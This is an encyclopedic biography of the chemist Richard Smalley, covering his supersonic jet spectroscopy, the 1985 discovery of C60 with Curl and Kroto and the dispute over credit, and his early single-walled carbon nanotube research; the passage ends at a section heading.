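# Richard E. Smalley: his career in chemistry, nanotechnology and energy

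## Who was Richard Smalley, and how did he come to build his instruments?

Richard Errett Smalley (1943–2005) was an American chemist who spent most of his career at Rice University in Houston, Texas. He shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Robert Curl, also of Rice, and Harold Kroto of the University of Sussex for discovering the fullerenes, closed cages of pure carbon, in 1985. Until then chemists knew only two crystalline forms of carbon, graphite and diamond (Maggio, *Bouncing Balls of Carbon*, 1994). Smalley later campaigned for public money for nanotechnology and for cheap, clean energy, but he made his name building instruments. Curl called him "by far the most talented constructor of scientific instrumentation I have ever known" (quoted in Bonolis, *Prof. Dr. Robert F. Curl > Research Profile*).

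### Education and industry

Smalley grew up in Kansas City, Missouri. His father kept a workshop in the basement, where Smalley built and repaired gadgets, and his mother taught him mechanical drawing so that he could design them more systematically. In *Richard E. Smalley*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Curl, Adams and Weisman (2021) call this an ideal foundation for a physical chemist who would design his own apparatus.

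The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957 led Smalley to choose a career in science. In *Richard E. Smalley*, his autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls a common belief at the time that the exciting work would be in science and technology. He chose chemistry over physics or engineering largely because of his aunt, Sara Jane Rhoads, a chemistry professor at the University of Wyoming. He worked in her organic chemistry laboratory in the summer of 1961 and, on her advice, enrolled that autumn at Hope College in Michigan. Two years later, his favourite professor there had died and the one he had hoped to do research with was retiring, so he transferred to the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor, where he took his BS in 1965. He learned mostly from fellow students there, including the mathematician John Seely Brown, who convinced Smalley's household that they could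 master any subject they chose.

He then went to work for the Shell Chemical Company at a large polypropylene plant in Woodbury, New Jersey, that ran day and night. The plant's catalyst was inefficient and left too much inorganic residue, or "ash", in the plastic, and Smalley worked with the chemical engineers on how the ash affected the product. His first boss, Donald Brath, taught his young staff that chemists can do anything. After two years Smalley moved to the technical centre on the same site, where he developed methods for analysing plastics. He had planned to leave for graduate school in 1968, but that year, during the Vietnam War, the government ended automatic draft deferments for graduate students, so he stayed at Shell, where his job still gave him a deferment. When that deferment also ended, he applied to Princeton, and he started there in the autumn of 1969.

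At Princeton he joined Elliot Bernstein, a new assistant professor who studied molecular crystals cooled in liquid helium. Smalley worked on 1,3,5-triazine, a ring like benzene with nitrogen in place of three of its carbons. They hoped to use it to test theories of the Jahn–Teller effect, the distortion of a highly symmetrical molecule when two of its electronic states have the same energy. Smalley made very pure samples, measured their faint absorption of ultraviolet light, and recorded how electric and magnetic fields changed it. The test failed because neighbouring molecules in the crystal pressed unevenly on each triazine ring and spoiled the symmetry on which the theory depended. Two papers came out of the thesis in 1973, and Curl and colleagues count 18 citations between them. They suspect that this experience led him to tell his own students later that there is no such thing as a failed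 experiment. Smalley credited Bernstein with showing him a more intense style of research than he had known. When he left Princeton, he knew a great deal about molecules held still near absolute zero but had learned very little about how they behave when free to rotate.

### Stopping the rotation

That gap mattered as soon as he reached the University of Chicago in the summer of 1973 for postdoctoral work with Donald Levy. Levy's group was using the newly available tunable dye lasers to study nitrogen dioxide (NO2), a brown gas whose molecules have only three atoms but whose visible spectrum nobody could interpret. Chemists regularly joked about how much effort they had spent on it, and in *Rotational Analysis of the NO2 6125-Å Region*, Monts, Soep and Zare (1979) put the total at about a thousand person-years.

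The trouble comes from the many ways a molecule can hold energy. A molecule absorbs light only when the light's energy matches the gap between two of its energy levels. When visible light excites the electrons, the molecule's vibration and rotation can change at the same time. One electronic transition therefore splits into many bands, one for each change of vibration, and each band splits into many lines, one for each change of rotation. In a gas at room temperature, the molecules are spread over many rotational levels, each occupied level adds its own lines, and the lines of neighbouring bands overlap. In NO2, the excited electronic states also disturb one another, which shifts the lines from the positions predicted by simple theory.

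Cooling removes most of the rotational part. For a bent molecule such as NO2, the number of rotational states that heat can populate grows roughly as the three-halves power of the absolute temperature. Cooling from about room temperature (300 K) to 30 K cuts that number about thirtyfold, and cooling to 3 K cuts it about a thousandfold. But NO2 in an ordinary vessel would freeze long before reaching 30 K.

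Smalley found a way around this problem in the Chicago chemistry library. Princeton required doctoral candidates to defend three original research proposals, and while looking for topics he read a paper by Yuan Lee and Stuart Rice on the reaction of fluorine with benzene. Lee and Rice remarked that the supersonic expansion they used to make their benzene beam removed nearly all the molecules' rotation. Smalley recalled thinking that, since he did not yet understand rotating molecules, perhaps he could simply stop them from rotating.

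In a supersonic expansion, gas at high pressure rushes through a small hole into a vacuum. Inside the reservoir the atoms fly in all directions at a wide range of speeds. As they crowd out through the hole they collide, and the collisions turn this random motion into motion in a single direction, until all the atoms travel forward at almost the same speed. Temperature measures the spread of speeds, so the gas is very cold even though it is moving fast. A molecule carried along in the stream gives up its rotation in gentle collisions with its cold neighbours. Then the gas thins out, the collisions stop, and the molecule flies on alone, too isolated to condense. The standard relation for an ideal gas, which Academia Sinica's *Molecular beam technique*, a set of lecture slides, includes, becomes for single atoms such as argon

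T₂/T₁ = (P₂/P₁)^(2/5)

where T₁ and P₁ are the temperature and pressure before the expansion and T₂ and P₂ those after it. A fall in pressure by a factor of 100,000 takes argon from 300 K to 3 K.

Smalley proposed to cool NO2 in this way and read the simplified spectrum with a dye laser. Levy worried that the molecules would pair up as N2O4 before they got cold enough. Smalley doubted that the jet alone would cool them enough, because the lowest rotational temperature he had seen reported for a molecule of more than two atoms was 30 K. He had therefore added a second stage to the plan, a ten-metre machine belonging to Lennard Wharton that would select molecules in a single rotational state. Wharton suggested trying the jet alone first. When told it would not be cold enough, he took down a notebook and asked whether 3 K would do, a temperature he had already measured in a beam of argon. Mixing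 a little NO2 into argon would address both concerns, because the argon would cool the NO2 molecules and keep them apart.

They recorded the first jet-cooled spectrum of NO2 on the night of 8 August 1974, the night Richard Nixon resigned. The published figure, which Academia Sinica reproduces, compares three spectra: NO2 in an ordinary gas cell at 300 K, a beam of pure NO2 at 30 K, and a beam of 5% NO2 in argon at 3 K. A fuller account followed in *The Fluorescence Excitation Spectrum of NO2 Rotationally Cooled* (1975), a conference abstract from Chicago. With only a few rotational levels still occupied, the lines were no longer crowded together, and the group could separate every band between 5,700 and 6,700 ångströms and assign its lines. Cooling could reduce crowding in the spectrum of almost any molecule. But the NO2 molecules kept most of their vibration, and the constants that describe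 the excited state varied so much from band to band that some other state had to be disturbing it. Monts and colleagues were still working out such disturbances at Columbia University in 1979.

Wharton brought back an idea for further cooling from a visit to Roger Campargue in France. A dense enough jet surrounds itself with shock waves, but inside them is a "zone of silence" where the gas is as cold as if it had expanded into a perfect vacuum. Campargue drew a beam from this zone with a skimmer, a cone with a very sharp edge. Wharton and Smalley realised that they didn't need a skimmer, because a laser beam passes through shock waves unharmed. With helium they now got below 1 K, cold enough for helium atoms to stick to iodine molecules. The forces between them are so weak that the pair would fall apart at once in a warm gas. By the time *The spectroscopy of very cold gases* surveyed the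 field in *Science* in 1981, chemists were applying the technique to porphyrins, a family of large ring molecules that includes the haem in blood.

### AP1 and AP2

These results made Smalley a sought-after candidate. He joined Rice as an assistant professor in 1976 because he admired Curl's laser spectroscopy and wanted to work with him. Curl was just as keen but held back, so that working with a senior partner would not make Smalley's own contributions harder to judge before the tenure decision. Rice gave Smalley little start-up money and a corner of another professor's laboratory. Promotion took nearly the usual time because Rice gave weight to teaching, for which Smalley had little time. According to Curl and colleagues, he received tenure in 1981 and became a full professor a year later. They date his named chair to 1983, but Hafner (2006), in *Richard Errett Smalley*, and Physics History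 Network's *Richard E. Smalley* give 1982.

His first apparatus at Rice, AP1, was a small jet machine like the one in Chicago, adapted for pulsed ultraviolet lasers so that his students could study benzene and related molecules. They used it to track how vibrational energy spreads through a molecule after light excites it.

For the far more ambitious AP2, Smalley proposed to the National Science Foundation a large vacuum chamber with nozzles that opened in short bursts, timed to a pulsed laser. A continuous jet floods the chamber with gas even between laser pulses, when nothing is being measured. With short bursts, the pumps could cope with a much denser jet, and he expected the beam's intensity and cooling to improve ten- to a hundredfold. AP2 soon cooled a polyatomic molecule's rotation to 0.17 K, a world record. The group also learned to measure spectra by ionization. One photon lifts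 the molecule to an excited state, which happens only if the wavelength is right, and a second photon knocks out an electron. Counting the ions at each wavelength gives the spectrum, and weighing them identifies the molecule.

Smalley's next step, in 1981, was to point a laser into the nozzle at a solid. AP2 then worked in this order:

1. A pulsed laser hits a solid target, such as a metal disc, and heats a spot on it to tens of thousands of degrees. That is hotter than the surface of most stars, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery of Fullerenes*, and it vaporizes any known material.
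2. A burst of high-pressure helium sweeps up the hot atoms. They lose heat to the helium and begin to stick together.
3. The mixture shoots through the nozzle into the vacuum. The expansion cools it to near absolute zero and the clumps stop growing.
4. A second laser knocks an electron out of the clumps, which leaves them with a positive charge.
5. An electric field gives every ion the same energy and sends it down a tube to a detector. The heavier ions are slower. Flight time rises as the square root of mass, so an ion four times as heavy takes twice as long. This last stage is a time-of-flight mass spectrometer.

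Chemists call such clumps clusters, which the Science History Institute defines as collections of atoms whose size and other properties lie between those of a molecule and a bulk solid. Researchers had long studied fine particles suspended in liquids, but AP2 let them count the atoms in each particle, for any element in the periodic table.

The oil company Exxon had meanwhile become a partner. In the late 1970s it was looking for ways to separate uranium isotopes with lasers, and Andrew Kaldor, who led part of that work, brought Smalley a volatile uranium compound to cool in AP2. Cooling sharpened the compound's infrared spectrum, as Exxon had hoped, but this success came after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, and within a year Exxon decided to leave the isotope business. Kaldor still wanted a machine. By Smalley's account, his group then designed a smaller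 version of AP2 under contract and built two copies. One, AP3, stayed at Rice, and the other went to Exxon's laboratories in New Jersey in late 1982. The laser-vaporization source followed as an accessory, and Exxon's chemists later saw the first odd pattern in carbon with this equipment.

Curl and colleagues instead say that Exxon paid for AP2 itself, and that Smalley finished it around 1982 as one of two identical units. Smalley's version fits the dates better, since AP2 could hardly have been cooling uranium compounds in 1979 if he finished it three years later.

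### Clusters before 1985

Curl joined the AP2 work in 1982. He, Smalley and Frank Tittel, a colleague at Rice, won support from the US Army to study clusters of silicon, germanium and gallium arsenide. The parts of computer chips were shrinking, and the three reasoned that a semiconductor must start to behave differently once most of its atoms lie at the surface. Kroto writes in *C60—The Third Man* that when he first toured the laboratory in 1984, Smalley had just shown that the molecule SiC2 is a triangle, not the straight line most chemists would have expected, and was vaporizing discs of silicon carbide.

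The Department of Energy funded Smalley's separate programme on metals. *Supersonic Metal Cluster Beams* (Smalley, 1985), his report to the department, covers the year that ended in April 1985, five months before the carbon experiments. The most visible success was a small reactor that fitted onto the cluster source and let the group measure how readily bare metal clusters take up gases such as hydrogen. A year earlier, Smalley had listed the reactor as a part-time project that might well fail.

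Charged clusters can be selected by mass and studied one size at a time, but they were harder to produce cold. Knocking an electron out of a cold cluster often leaves it vibrating, and so warm again. The alternative was to make the ions inside the nozzle and let the expansion cool them, but positive ions repel each other, and a dense group of them would fly apart and heat up. The group used enough helium to cool the freed electrons along with the ions, so the mixture carried no net charge and stayed together and cold.

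With mass-selected ions, the group could fire a laser at clusters of one size and weigh the pieces. Iron and niobium clusters lost one atom at a time, whatever their size. Silicon and germanium clusters tended to split into large chunks of 6 to 11 atoms. Smalley attributed the difference to bonding, which changes smoothly as a metal cluster grows but switches rather abruptly in a semiconductor. In its simplest form, the experiment needed three lasers and 18 separately timed events. A handful of undergraduates did nearly all the work on another instrument, which trapped metal clusters in a magnetic field and weighed them by the frequency at which they circled.

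### Working style

Curl remembered that Smalley would think through a new field quietly at home, work out the problems, and design an instrument to explore it. Others heard about it when construction began, and data usually followed about six months later. The group ran the machine together, and in the fullerene years they met every morning. Each student or postdoc brought charts and reported on the previous day, everyone argued until they agreed what the results meant, and Smalley told each of them what he expected that day. Hafner recalled that the details discussed in a meeting would often give way to a "hypnotic description" of where a project was going. James Heath, a graduate student who was new to AP2, once telephoned Smalley at home around three in the morning because he did not know how to switch it off. Heath expected a scolding, but Smalley was delighted that he was still at work.

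Bruce Weisman, who knew Smalley from Chicago and joined the Rice faculty in 1979, remembers that he could be charming but also blunt and careless of other people's feelings. In the memoir by Curl and colleagues, Weisman singles out Smalley's "research courage", a willingness to stop work that was going well and start on something uncertain. Smalley opened up jet spectroscopy, led the field as it grew popular, and then left it. By 1992 both he and Curl thought too many people were working on fullerenes. Curl went back to his earlier research, and Smalley turned to carbon nanotubes, where he had no track record or assured funding.

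Smalley's AP2 machine ran until late 1990 and led to about seventy publications. He then had it taken apart and sold the pieces to other research groups, except for the main chamber, which went to a scrap-metal dealer on the Houston Ship Channel.

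## How was C60 discovered, and what is disputed about the credit?

The best-known result from AP2 came from an experiment that Smalley had put off for sixteen months. In September 1985 the group was looking for chains of carbon atoms when it found C60, a molecule whose 60 atoms are arranged like the corners of the panels on a soccer ball. Smalley and Kroto later quarrelled over who had worked out its shape.

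### Kroto's question

Between 1975 and 1978, Kroto and a group of Canadian radio astronomers discovered chains of five to nine carbon atoms in the cold, dark clouds between the stars. Each chain had a hydrogen atom at one end and a nitrogen atom at the other. Astronomers had assumed that molecules with more than three or four atoms of carbon, nitrogen or oxygen would be too rare to detect, and nobody could explain how the chains got there. In *C60*, an account of that molecule's discovery, Kroto (1992) recalls deciding by the early 1980s that the chains must come from red giants, swollen old stars that are sometimes rich in carbon. One such star, IRC+10216, was blowing both carbon chains and dust into space.

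When Kroto saw AP2 vaporizing silicon carbide in 1984, he realized that replacing the silicon carbide with a graphite disc would produce something like the atmosphere of a carbon star. Curl liked the idea, partly because carbon chains might also explain the diffuse interstellar bands, absorption features in starlight that had puzzled astronomers for decades.

Smalley was less interested. He and Curl were busy with semiconductor clusters, and the carbon project had no obvious use outside astronomy. Exxon's chemists were also working on carbon with the machine that Smalley's group had built for them, and the American Chemical Society quotes him as wanting to avoid "needless overlap and competition".

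In 1984 the Exxon chemists Eric Rohlfing, Donald Cox and Andrew Kaldor reported clusters of up to 190 carbon atoms. Above about 40 atoms, they detected only clusters with an even number of atoms. *Down-to-Earth Studies of Carbon Clusters*, a later review by Smalley, says they suggested that these clusters might be carbyne, a hypothetical form of carbon made of straight, triply bonded chains. C60 gave the tallest peak among the large clusters in their published spectra, but it was not much taller than the others, and nobody singled it out.

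In August 1985 Smalley decided to have AP2's control program rewritten and to review the semiconductor work, which left time for carbon experiments. Kroto remembers Curl phoning to ask whether he wanted to come or be sent the data. Curl and colleagues write that Smalley invited Kroto, then called back to say he didn't need to come because Exxon's results had made the work much less novel. Kroto arrived anyway on 28 August.

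### The first days of September

The graduate students James Heath, Sean O'Brien and Yuan Liu had already tested the machine with carbon. Curl and colleagues write that during those tests the students noticed that C60 stood out from its neighbours, but Kroto writes that the students noticed nothing unusual. A modest peak would not have caused much excitement, because chemists had seen such peaks in clusters of several elements and called them "magic numbers" because they could not explain them.

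The experiments proper began on Sunday, 1 September. The students ran the machine and Kroto suggested what to try. He had come for evidence that carbon would form chains like those in space. They added gases such as hydrogen and ammonia to the carbon, and within a week they had that evidence.

Meanwhile, the height of a peak at mass 720 varied oddly between runs, going off the scale in some and looking quite ordinary in others. A carbon atom has a mass of 12 units, so the peak came from a cluster of 60 atoms. On Wednesday, 4 September, Liu wrote in the laboratory notebook that C60 and C70 were "very strong!" Smalley later credited Heath with noticing that C60 could dominate the spectrum. According to *The Disputed Birth of Buckyballs* (Taubes, 1991), a report in *Science*, Heath credited Kroto, who seized on anything unusual that appeared on the screen.

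At a meeting on Friday, 6 September, Curl suggested looking for the conditions that made the C60 peak most prominent. That evening it reached 30 times the height of the C62 peak. Curl and colleagues credit this run to Heath. In *C60—The Third Man*, Kroto credits the run to O'Brien and says Heath found the best conditions over the weekend. The ratio of 40 to 1 in other accounts comes from the 1985 letter by Kroto, Heath and colleagues, *C60*, and probably reflects the weekend's tuning.

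The letter compares spectra from three settings of the nozzle:

| Conditions in the nozzle | Large clusters in the beam |
|---|---|
| Laser fires after most of the helium has passed (below 10 torr, about a hundredth of an atmosphere) | Even-numbered clusters of 38 to 120 atoms; C60 is the most common but does not dominate |
| Laser fires when the helium is densest (about one atmosphere) | C60 is about five times as strong as its neighbours, except C70 |
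| Dense helium, plus a small cup that delays the expansion | C60 makes up more than half of the large clusters and C70 about 5% |

Denser helium and a longer wait gave the clusters more chances to collide and react before the expansion cooled the gas and stopped the reactions. C60 survived but most of the other clusters did not, so the group concluded that C60 must be unusually unreactive.

That was hard to reconcile with what they knew about carbon. In graphite, each atom is bonded to three neighbours in a flat sheet of hexagons. An atom at the edge of a torn sheet lacks a neighbour and has a "dangling" bond that reacts easily. In benzene, hydrogen atoms fill these bonds at the edge, but the mass of C60 showed that it contained no hydrogen. A fragment of diamond would have dangling bonds all over its surface. There was also no reason for a flake of 60 atoms to be much more stable than one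 of 58 or 62.

The group considered two possible structures for C60. One was a stack of flat sheets whose edges somehow satisfied each other's free bonds. Kroto's version had four layers, of 6, 24, 24 and 6 atoms. The other was a sheet curled into a closed shape, which would have no edges.

By Monday, 9 September, the group was mostly discussing closed cages. Kroto recalled the geodesic dome that the architect Buckminster Fuller had designed for the 1967 world fair in Montreal. He also remembered a "stardome", a cardboard globe of the night sky he had once made for his children, which seemed to include pentagons as well as hexagons. It was in a box in England, and Kroto thought of asking his wife to count its corners, but by the time he got back from a group dinner at a Mexican restaurant it was the middle of the night there.

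Smalley went home and tried to generate a cage on his computer. When that failed, he cut hexagons about an inch on a side out of a legal pad and taped them together. He had to cheat to make the sheet curve, and even then it would not close. Around midnight, over a beer, he remembered the pentagons in Kroto's stardome. He cut one out and taped hexagons around it, and they formed a bowl without cheating. He kept going until he had a ball with 60 corners.

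On Tuesday morning Smalley tossed the model onto the table in his office. Curl, the group's sceptic, wanted to know whether the structure obeyed the rules of carbon bonding. He and Kroto went over the model with a marker and within minutes had given every atom two single bonds and one double bond. Smalley also called Bill Veech, the chair of mathematics at Rice, who rang back to say that the model was a soccer ball, which none of them had noticed.

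Kroto delayed his flight by a day to help write the paper. He remembers the group sending it to *Nature* by courier on Wednesday, 11 September, the day he flew home. Curl and colleagues say it was sent on 12 September, and the journal recorded receiving it on the 13th.

### Why twelve pentagons?

Smalley had found by trial and error something that mathematicians already knew. Three hexagons that meet at a corner fill the full 360 degrees and lie flat. Two hexagons and a pentagon fill only 348 degrees, so the sheet has to bend to close the gap. Euler's formula gives the exact number of pentagons. If a closed cage has V corners (atoms), E edges (bonds) and F faces (rings), then

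V − E + F = 2

Each atom has bonds to three neighbours and each bond joins two atoms, so E = 3V/2. With p pentagons and h hexagons, F = p + h, and the formula becomes

p + h − V/2 = 2, or 6p + 6h − 3V = 12

The rings have 5p + 6h sides in total. Every bond is a side of two rings, so 5p + 6h = 2E = 3V. Putting this in place of 3V cancels the hexagons and leaves

p = 12

V = (60 + 6h)/3 = 20 + 2h

Every cage has exactly 12 pentagons, so hexagons alone can never form one, which is why Smalley's first attempt failed. C60 has 20 hexagons and C70 has 25. A cage always has an even number of atoms. The smallest, C20, has no hexagons, and a cage exists for every larger even number except 22.

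This also explained Exxon's pattern. In a cluster with an odd number of atoms, the atoms cannot all have three neighbours, so at least one has an unused bond. Smalley began calling the whole family fullerenes.

The geometry also gives a reason for the cage to have 60 atoms. Carbon compounds with two pentagons side by side tend to be unstable. If no two pentagons touch, each needs five atoms of its own, so twelve pentagons need 60. Tom Schmalz and his colleagues in Galveston proved that the next cage with separate pentagons is C70, the other strong peak in the Rice spectra. Kroto had guessed this from playing with models, and he writes that it removed his last doubts. Every atom in C60 also has the same surroundings, so the strain of bending is spread evenly over the cage. Smalley thought this was why C60 was even less reactive than the other fullerenes.

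### From a peak to a substance

*Nature* published the letter on 14 November 1985. Kroto and colleagues called the structure "somewhat speculative". They had measured the cluster's mass, but 60 carbon atoms have the same mass in any arrangement. Curl and colleagues recall that many readers, including the journal's reviewers, found the evidence flimsy. Curl suspects the reviewers recommended the paper partly out of self-interest, because they would look very bad if they rejected it and it was right, whereas Kroto and colleagues would take the blame if it was wrong.

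The first test was to put an atom inside the cage, which the letter estimated to be about 7 ångströms across. On the day Kroto left, Heath tried iron without success. The next day he tried lanthanum and found a stable cluster of C60 with one lanthanum atom. This was consistent with a hollow molecule, but the mass alone could not show whether the metal was inside or stuck to the outside. Later experiments at Rice strengthened the case. When the group trapped atoms of different sizes, the smallest cage that still held each atom was about the size expected from the atom's diameter.

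In one of O'Brien's reactivity tests, each cluster collided about 10,000 times with nitric oxide molecules. The odd-numbered clusters reacted, but C60 and nearly all the even-numbered clusters above about 40 atoms did not. The group also broke up charged clusters with a laser. Flat sheets and chains would most easily lose three atoms at a time, but the large even clusters lost two at a time until they reached 32 atoms, when they burst into small pieces. Smalley knew of no structure other than a closed cage that could explain this.

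The group could not get an ordinary laser spectrum of C60, the kind of measurement Smalley had designed his machines to make. It scanned large parts of the visible and ultraviolet with the two-photon method, but excited C60 molecules lost their energy too quickly to absorb the second photon. The group also tried hard to make C60 in bulk with elaborate laser systems, but failed. Kroto and his colleagues at Rice used to talk about the little vial of C60 they would one day hold. Smalley guessed that the C60 would be yellow, and Kroto guessed pink.

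A much simpler method worked: evaporating graphite in helium or argon. Wolfgang Krätschmer in Heidelberg and Donald Huffman in Arizona had been using it to make carbon dust as a stand-in for interstellar dust. In 1989, with Krätschmer's student Konstantinos Fostiropoulos, they reported that soot made at higher gas pressure had four weak infrared bands, the exact number theorists had predicted for C60. Kroto was chagrined, because he and a student at Sussex had made soot the same way three years earlier and had dropped the project for lack of money.

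Kroto's group now tried again. On 6 August 1990 his student Jonathan Hare found that benzene left on the soot over a weekend had turned slightly red. Four days later *Nature* asked Kroto to review a paper by Krätschmer, Huffman, Fostiropoulos and Lowell Lamb. They had heated the soot to drive off a brown material, dissolved that material in benzene to give a red solution, and grown crystals. X-ray and electron diffraction showed that the crystals were made of balls 7 ångströms across and 3 ångströms apart. Kroto recommended publication without delay.

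The remaining test was nuclear magnetic resonance, in which carbon atoms with different surroundings give different signals. All 60 atoms in the soccer ball have the same surroundings, so the spectrum should be a single line. Kroto had wanted this result since 1985 and got it five years later. In solution, C60 was magenta, closer to Kroto's guess about its color than to Smalley's. Laboratories around the world could now make the molecule, and most of the remaining doubt about its structure disappeared.

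### The quarrel

Others had pictured the molecule before Smalley and Kroto. In 1966 David Jones, writing as "Daedalus" in *New Scientist*, imagined that pentagons would close sheets of graphite into hollow balloons. Eiji Osawa suggested in a Japanese journal in 1970 that C60 itself should be stable, and two Soviet chemists, Bochvar and Gal'pern, published calculations on it a few years later. Kroto said in his Nobel lecture, *Symmetry, space, stars and C60*, that nobody at Rice had known of this work. The new finding in 1985 was that C60 forms by itself in hot carbon vapour.

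Smalley and Kroto agreed on most of what happened on 9 September, and neither claimed to have been the first to suggest a cage. But Smalley told Taubes that Kroto had been "somewhat of a flatlander" until he saw the paper model. Kroto called this "patently false" and said he had proposed a flat model but had also seen the appeal of a cage. Two of the three other witnesses supported Kroto on this point. Heath remembered him suggesting both, when everyone was trying everything, and O'Brien recalled him insisting that only a closed ball could be so unreactive. Curl, the third, offered no view.

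Accounts differ on how clearly Kroto described the pentagons. Kroto said that he had described the stardome, with its hexagons and pentagons, at midday and again at dinner, and had thought it might have 60 corners. Smalley remembered a vague remark about a dome that "somehow included pentagons as well as hexagons". Curl could not say who had first brought up domes. When Kroto got home he found that the stardome did have 60 corners, which confirms that he had the right object in mind, but not that he had described it clearly. By Smalley's own account, he tried a pentagon because he remembered what Kroto had said. Kroto never disputed that Smalley had built the model. Curl and colleagues later wrote of "an important hint by Kroto", which seems fair to both. Heath was less interested in who had pictured what. Smalley had stayed up all night working on the structure, while Kroto, Heath said,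 "didn't believe it enough" to do the same.

The evidence favours Kroto as the source of the name "buckminsterfullerene". He said he had proposed it while they were writing the paper and had to talk the others into it. Curl agreed that Kroto had needed to convince him. In 1991 Smalley could not remember who had thought of the name and admitted he liked it less than Kroto did. Two years later, in a passage quoted in Chemistry Explained, he traced it to the group's early attempts to picture the cluster, when he had asked Kroto which architect built big domes. Discover magazine later credited Smalley alone with both the discovery and the name.

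These differences mattered more because the collaboration was already under strain. The first draft of the lanthanum paper did not list Kroto as an author and only thanked him for "stimulating discussions". Kroto said that he had suggested trapping a metal atom, while Heath thought any chemist would have had the idea. Kroto was furious. After a day Smalley added Kroto's name, but said that Kroto would be an author on later papers only if he took an active part in the work. Kroto began flying to Houston every four to six weeks and staying for two or three weeks each time.

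In March 1986 Kroto gave a lecture at Rice. Smalley thought it made Kroto sound like the man with the ideas and the Rice group sound like his technicians. Heath, Curl and O'Brien saw nothing wrong with the lecture at first, though Heath later said he could see Smalley's point. Smalley complained to Kroto, and by Kroto's account their relationship "deteriorated overnight". The collaboration ended in April 1987, after eight visits by Kroto. Smalley told Taubes that he felt sheepish about the quarrel and called it a "silly issue".

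### The 1996 Nobel Prize

On 9 October 1996 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (1996) announced that Curl, Kroto and Smalley would share the chemistry prize "for their discovery of fullerenes". Each received a third, so the Academy did not take sides in the dispute.

No more than three people can share a Nobel Prize, and this one left out several who had been essential to the work. Heath and O'Brien had run the machine, found the conditions that isolated C60, and co-signed the letter to *Nature*. Liu had worked on the experiments and written the notebook entry of 4 September, but is named only in the letter's acknowledgements. Krätschmer and Huffman had made C60 in quantities that any chemist could study, but the citation covered only the discovery. In his Nobel lecture, Kroto said that all the scientists, including the research students, had played crucial roles, and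 he called Krätschmer and Huffman's advance "one of the most beautiful pieces of fundamental science". Smalley, in his own lecture, gave some of the credit to carbon for what he called its "genius for spontaneously assembling into fullerenes" (quoted in SPIE's *True Genius*).

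## What did Smalley do with carbon nanotubes at Rice?

By 1993 Smalley had a new subject to replace fullerenes: single-walled carbon nanotubes. That year Sumio Iijima of NEC and Donald Bethune of IBM independently reported carbon tubes with walls one atom thick. Iijima had found tubes with several nested walls two years earlier. Both groups made the single-walled tubes by adding metal to a carbon arc, the apparatus chemists already used to make C60 in bulk. Iijima and Ichihashi reported theirs in *Single-shell carbon nanotubes of 1-nm diameter* (1993). *Cobalt-catalysed growth of carbon nanotubes with single-atomic-layer walls*, from Bethune's group, described tubes about 1.2 nanometres wide that formed a web through the soot.

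A single-walled nanotube is a stretched fullerene. Its wall consists of hexagons, and half a fullerene closes each end. Physics World's *Carbon nanotubes* explains that this is why a tube can be no narrower than a fullerene molecule. Each cap has six pentagons, so a closed tube has twelve, the same number as C60.

Smalley moved all his research to carbon nanotubes. Curl and colleagues remember his motto as "If it ain't tubes, we don't do it." He had been attracted by predictions that the tubes would be the strongest material imaginable for their weight and that one type, the armchair, would conduct electricity extremely well.

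### Why the angle matters

The second prediction was that a tube could be a metal or a semiconductor depending on how the sheet was rolled. Mildred Dresselhaus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her colleagues, along with two other groups, calculated this in 1992.

To label a tube, start at one hexagon in a flat sheet and take n steps along a row of hexagons, then m steps along another row at 60 degrees to the first. Roll up the sheet so that the last hexagon lands on the first, and the result is an (n,m) tube. If m is zero, the bonds around the rim form a zigzag. If n equals m, they look like a row of armchairs. All other tubes are "chiral", with the hexagons spiralling around the axis. The diameter in nanometres is

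d = 0.0783 × √(n² + nm + m²)

Electrons travel through the sheet as waves. In a flat sheet, the filled energy levels touch the empty ones only for waves with a few particular wavelengths and directions, and these are the waves that can carry a current. Rolling the sheet adds a condition: a wave that runs around the tube must meet itself in step, so it has to complete a whole number of cycles. The current-carrying wave completes (n − m)/3 cycles. If n − m is a multiple of three, the wave fits and the tube is a metal. Otherwise it does not fit, and electrons need extra energy, the band gap, before they can carry a current. Wildöer, Venema and colleagues (1998), in *Electronic structure of atomically resolved carbon nanotubes*, give the size of the gap as

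E = 2γa/d

where a is the distance between neighbouring atoms (0.142 nanometres) and γ, about 2.7 electronvolts (eV), measures how easily electrons pass between them. These formulas give the following values for four tubes of similar width:

| Tube | Angle from zigzag | Diameter (nm) | n − m | Predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10,10), armchair | 30° | 1.36 | 0 | Metal |
| (11,9), chiral | 27° | 1.36 | 2 | Semiconductor, gap 0.56 eV |
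| (12,6), chiral | 19° | 1.24 | 6 | Metal, or very nearly |
| (17,0), zigzag | 0° | 1.33 | 17 | Semiconductor, gap 0.58 eV |

The first two tubes differ by a turn of three degrees and are almost the same width. A third of all possible tubes should be metals, but more detailed theories predicted that the curve of the wall would open a tiny band gap, about 0.01 eV, in the chiral ones. Smalley wanted the armchair tubes because they would have no gap.

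### Tubes from a laser and an oven

To make tubes, Smalley went back to firing a laser at graphite, as in the C60 experiments, but now in a hot oven instead of a cold jet. Guo, Nikolaev and colleagues (1995), in *Catalytic growth of single-walled nanotubes by laser vaporization*, reported that a mixture of cobalt and nickel turned about half of the vaporized carbon into single-walled tubes. These carried much less stray carbon on their surfaces than tubes from an arc. By 1996 the group had raised the yield above 70% with this procedure:

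1. A graphite rod containing a little cobalt and nickel, 1.2% of its atoms, sits in an oven at 1200 °C while argon flows past it.
2. A green laser pulse hits the rod. An infrared pulse follows 50 billionths of a second later and makes the graphite vaporize more evenly. The lasers fire ten times a second.
3. The vapour condenses in the hot argon, and the carbon grows into tubes.
4. Heating the product to 1000 °C in a vacuum drives off C60 and other small fullerenes.

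Without metal, the same kind of vapour forms closed cages. Smalley's group suggested that a single nickel or cobalt atom attaches to the open edge of a growing cage and "scoots" around it, helping the carbon rearrange into hexagons. Six pentagons make a cap, and the wall then grows straight because the metal keeps removing the extra pentagons that would close it. The group's calculations also favoured armchair tubes, whose edge atoms can pair up in triple bonds, leaving no dangling bonds. Among young tubes of 250 to 600 atoms, the (10,10) armchair had the lowest energy.

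### The ropes of 1996

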